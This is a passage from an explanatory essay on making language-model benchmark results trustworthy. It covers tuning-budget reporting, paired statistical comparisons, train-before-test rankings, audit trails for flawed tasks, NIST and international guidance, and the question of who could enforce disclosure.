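where $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of the observed scores that are no higher than *v*. For model B and three trials, the chance of finding the 78% setting at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. The chance that the best is 74% is 0.8³ − 0.6³, or 29.6%. Continuing down the list and averaging gives 74.2%.

| Trials | Model A, expected best | Model B, expected best |
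|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 76.2% |

A is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, but comparing the best scores (74% and 78%) would not show this.

Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real experiments. In sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did better than a neural network when each got fewer than ten trials, but worse when they got more. They also re-examined a comparison of four models on SciTail, a set of science questions, whose creators had reported that their own model was the best. That model needed about 20 trials to reach its published score, while the simplest baseline needed two. All four models improved substantially with more trials, and which one scored best depended on how many they got. The creators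 had apparently tuned the baselines too little, which can make a new model look better even if its own score is accurate.

This method makes unequal effort visible but doesn't remove selection bias. Every figure in the table is still the best of several validation scores and so partly reflects luck, which means the developer still needs a separate test. The formula also assumes independent random trials, so it doesn't apply when someone adjusts settings by hand after each result. Nor can it account for the years of experience a team uses to decide where to start looking.

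The formula also tends to give figures that are too low, because it allows the same trial to come up twice. Without repeats, model B's figure for three trials would be 75.8% instead of 74.2%. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) examines the formula's weaknesses.

Few companies train a full-size language model 20 times, so budget reporting is better suited to searches that need less compute, such as searches over prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested a correction called SIREN on prompts. It gives a separate result for each search budget and lets researchers compare budgets they fixed in advance.

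### Paired comparisons and question-level results

A leaderboard that shows one model at 72% and another at 70% on the same 500 questions doesn't show how often the two models disagree, which readers need to know to judge the lead.

| | Models that often disagree | Models that rarely disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 320 questions | 345 questions |
| Only A right | 40 | 15 |
| Only B right | 30 | 5 |
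| Both wrong | 110 | 135 |
| A's lead | 2 points | 2 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | −1.3 to 5.3 points | 0.3 to 3.7 points |

If only A is right on *a* questions and only B on *b*, the standard error of the lead is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

The lead is clear in the second column and could easily be luck in the first, although the leaderboard would look the same. Someone who had only the two scores and treated them as independent would get an interval for the lead of −3.6 to 7.6 points in both cases. If the models answer partly at random, evaluators should run each one on the test several times and compare the models' average results on each question.

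These intervals make it harder to present noise as progress, but they don't correct for choosing the highest scorer among many variants. If A was the best of 20, that choice biases its whole interval upward.

Releasing question-level results lets others do this calculation and more elaborate ones. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend statistical models that also estimate each question's difficulty. NIST demonstrated the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. SWE-bench keeps its official submissions in a public repository. Xu and colleagues needed results for each task to estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the leading score.

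These records also show which questions a developer left out. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI used 484, because the other 16 didn't run reliably on its computers. Developers usually exclude tasks for technical reasons, but the exclusions matter when models' scores are close. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75.1%. Depending on how it would do on the other 23 tasks, its score on the full set could be from 71.6% to 76.2%.

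Publishing question-by-question results for a hidden test risks revealing its answers. On a yes-or-no test, the results of a single submission would reveal all of them. Organisers can wait to publish until they retire the questions, or let a trusted outsider do the calculations. Even on a public test, the results show only what happened in the run that the developer chose to submit.

### Giving every model the same preparation

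Disclosure doesn't help much when one model has been trained more than another on the kind of task being tested. In two studies, Moritz Hardt's group tested his remedy of training every model on the same task data before comparing them.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. When the original training used the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. They then trained all the models further on similar questions, about 100,000 for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

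To check this explanation, they gave the extra training to only some of a group of older models. Those models led the rest by 9 and 22 points, much as the newer models had, and the leads disappeared when both groups were trained again. Memorised test questions are an unlikely cause, because on two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Developers had evidently made their models better at this type of test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider that legitimate, but think it makes the scores a poor basis for comparing models.

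Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the experiment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they always disagree. Preparing the models equally raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs of models on average, instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

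More consistent rankings may still be of little use for comparing two leading models of similar size. The models tested ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after the extra training, a single factor closely related to the computing power used to build a model explained 86% of the variation in scores. The rankings may therefore be consistent across benchmarks mainly because bigger models tend to score higher.

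The method also measures how well a model performs after extra training rather than as the developer sells it. Say model X scores 80% as released and 82% after the extra training, while model Y goes from 60% to 85%. Ranking the models by their scores after training would help a hospital that plans to train one on its own records, but it would mislead a customer who wants to use a model as released, for whom X is better. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept this and recommend publishing both kinds of result.

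Whoever chooses the training data can also use that choice to manipulate the ranking. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), a small model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four datasets its 1,000 training examples came from.

The proposed alternative needs only one solved example. The model first practises on that example, then answers the test questions repeatedly, without seeing the correct answers, and gets a reward when an answer matches its own most common one. Before this training, specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led the original by 27 points on average, and afterwards the gap almost disappeared. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its advantage, so the training doesn't erase every real difference. Models did nearly as well on a half of the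 test they hadn't practised on, which eases the concern that practising on the test's own questions is cheating.

Hardt's group has published its code, and Zhang (2026) links to a leaderboard based on the method. Commercial leaderboards are unlikely to adopt the method soon, because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models and many newer benchmarks come without training data.

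### Audit trails and official guidance

The audit trail that Ganhotra proposed in November 2026 would travel with the score and state:

- how people reviewed the questions, and which ones they removed
- any requirements that the tests check but the tasks don't mention
- what the organisers did to detect or limit leaked answers
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner questions, if part of the benchmark is known to be better than the rest.

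The second score can change a ranking. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found about 82 seriously flawed tasks, leaving 418 without known flaws. Suppose model A solves 350 of the 418 and 50 of the flawed tasks, while model B solves 335 of the 418 and 70 of the flawed tasks. Model B ranks first overall, with 81.0% to A's 80.0%, but A leads on the 418 tasks, with 83.7% to B's 80.1%.

But an audit can introduce its own bias. OpenAI looked for flaws only among tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, so removing the flawed ones would raise o3's score in particular. Audits are also fallible and expensive. Three experts had independently reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark, yet flawed tasks remained, and the later audit of SWE-Bench Pro had five engineers review each flagged task. OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't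 calculate the second score.

Ganhotra's list addresses bad questions and contamination but omits the number of variants tried, so a developer could satisfy all of it and still publish whichever of 50 checkpoints got the luckiest score. Adding that number would take almost no effort.

Official guidance has started to cover some of this. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests, including how to analyse and report results, and asked for comments by the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued more specific advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure and to check whether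 the test has enough questions. Anyone who revises a prompt or scoring rule after seeing results should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. These records would reveal much of the tuning that is not visible on leaderboards now.

But the advice is for outside evaluators and doesn't bind the companies that announce scores. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but it is about evaluating severe risks and doesn't regulate the benchmark tables in product launches.

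### Who would enforce the rules?

Developers can easily report their own results, but outsiders often can't check them. Companies sometimes disclose unflattering facts. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk because of evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies still published the scores. Many more people see a headline score than its footnote, so voluntary disclosure does a company little harm.

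A leaderboard operator can demand more, because companies want to be listed. But it has a conflict of interest when those companies are also its customers, as some of Arena's are. There is no evidence that payments have changed any Arena rating, and the rules Arena adopted after it began selling evaluations are stricter in some ways than the old ones. But it still doesn't publish the scores of rejected variants, which is probably the disclosure its customers would like least. An operator could reduce the conflict by charging everyone the same fee before the test and publishing every result.

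Independent evaluators have less reason to please developers, though they need money and access to the models. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified with its own fixed set of tools, but it also built FrontierMath with OpenAI's money. Government funding avoids this reliance on developers' money. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

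Independent evaluators can still test a model badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testers learn little about what a model can do if they use an unsuitable prompt, and Lambert thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is. Developers will complain, sometimes correctly, that an outsider set up their model badly. An evaluator could let developers supply the prompt and tools before the test, and rerun the test only for faults that the evaluator can confirm itself. If the evaluator scored the released model once, on questions that nobody had used to choose that model, it wouldn't need to know how many versions the company had tried.
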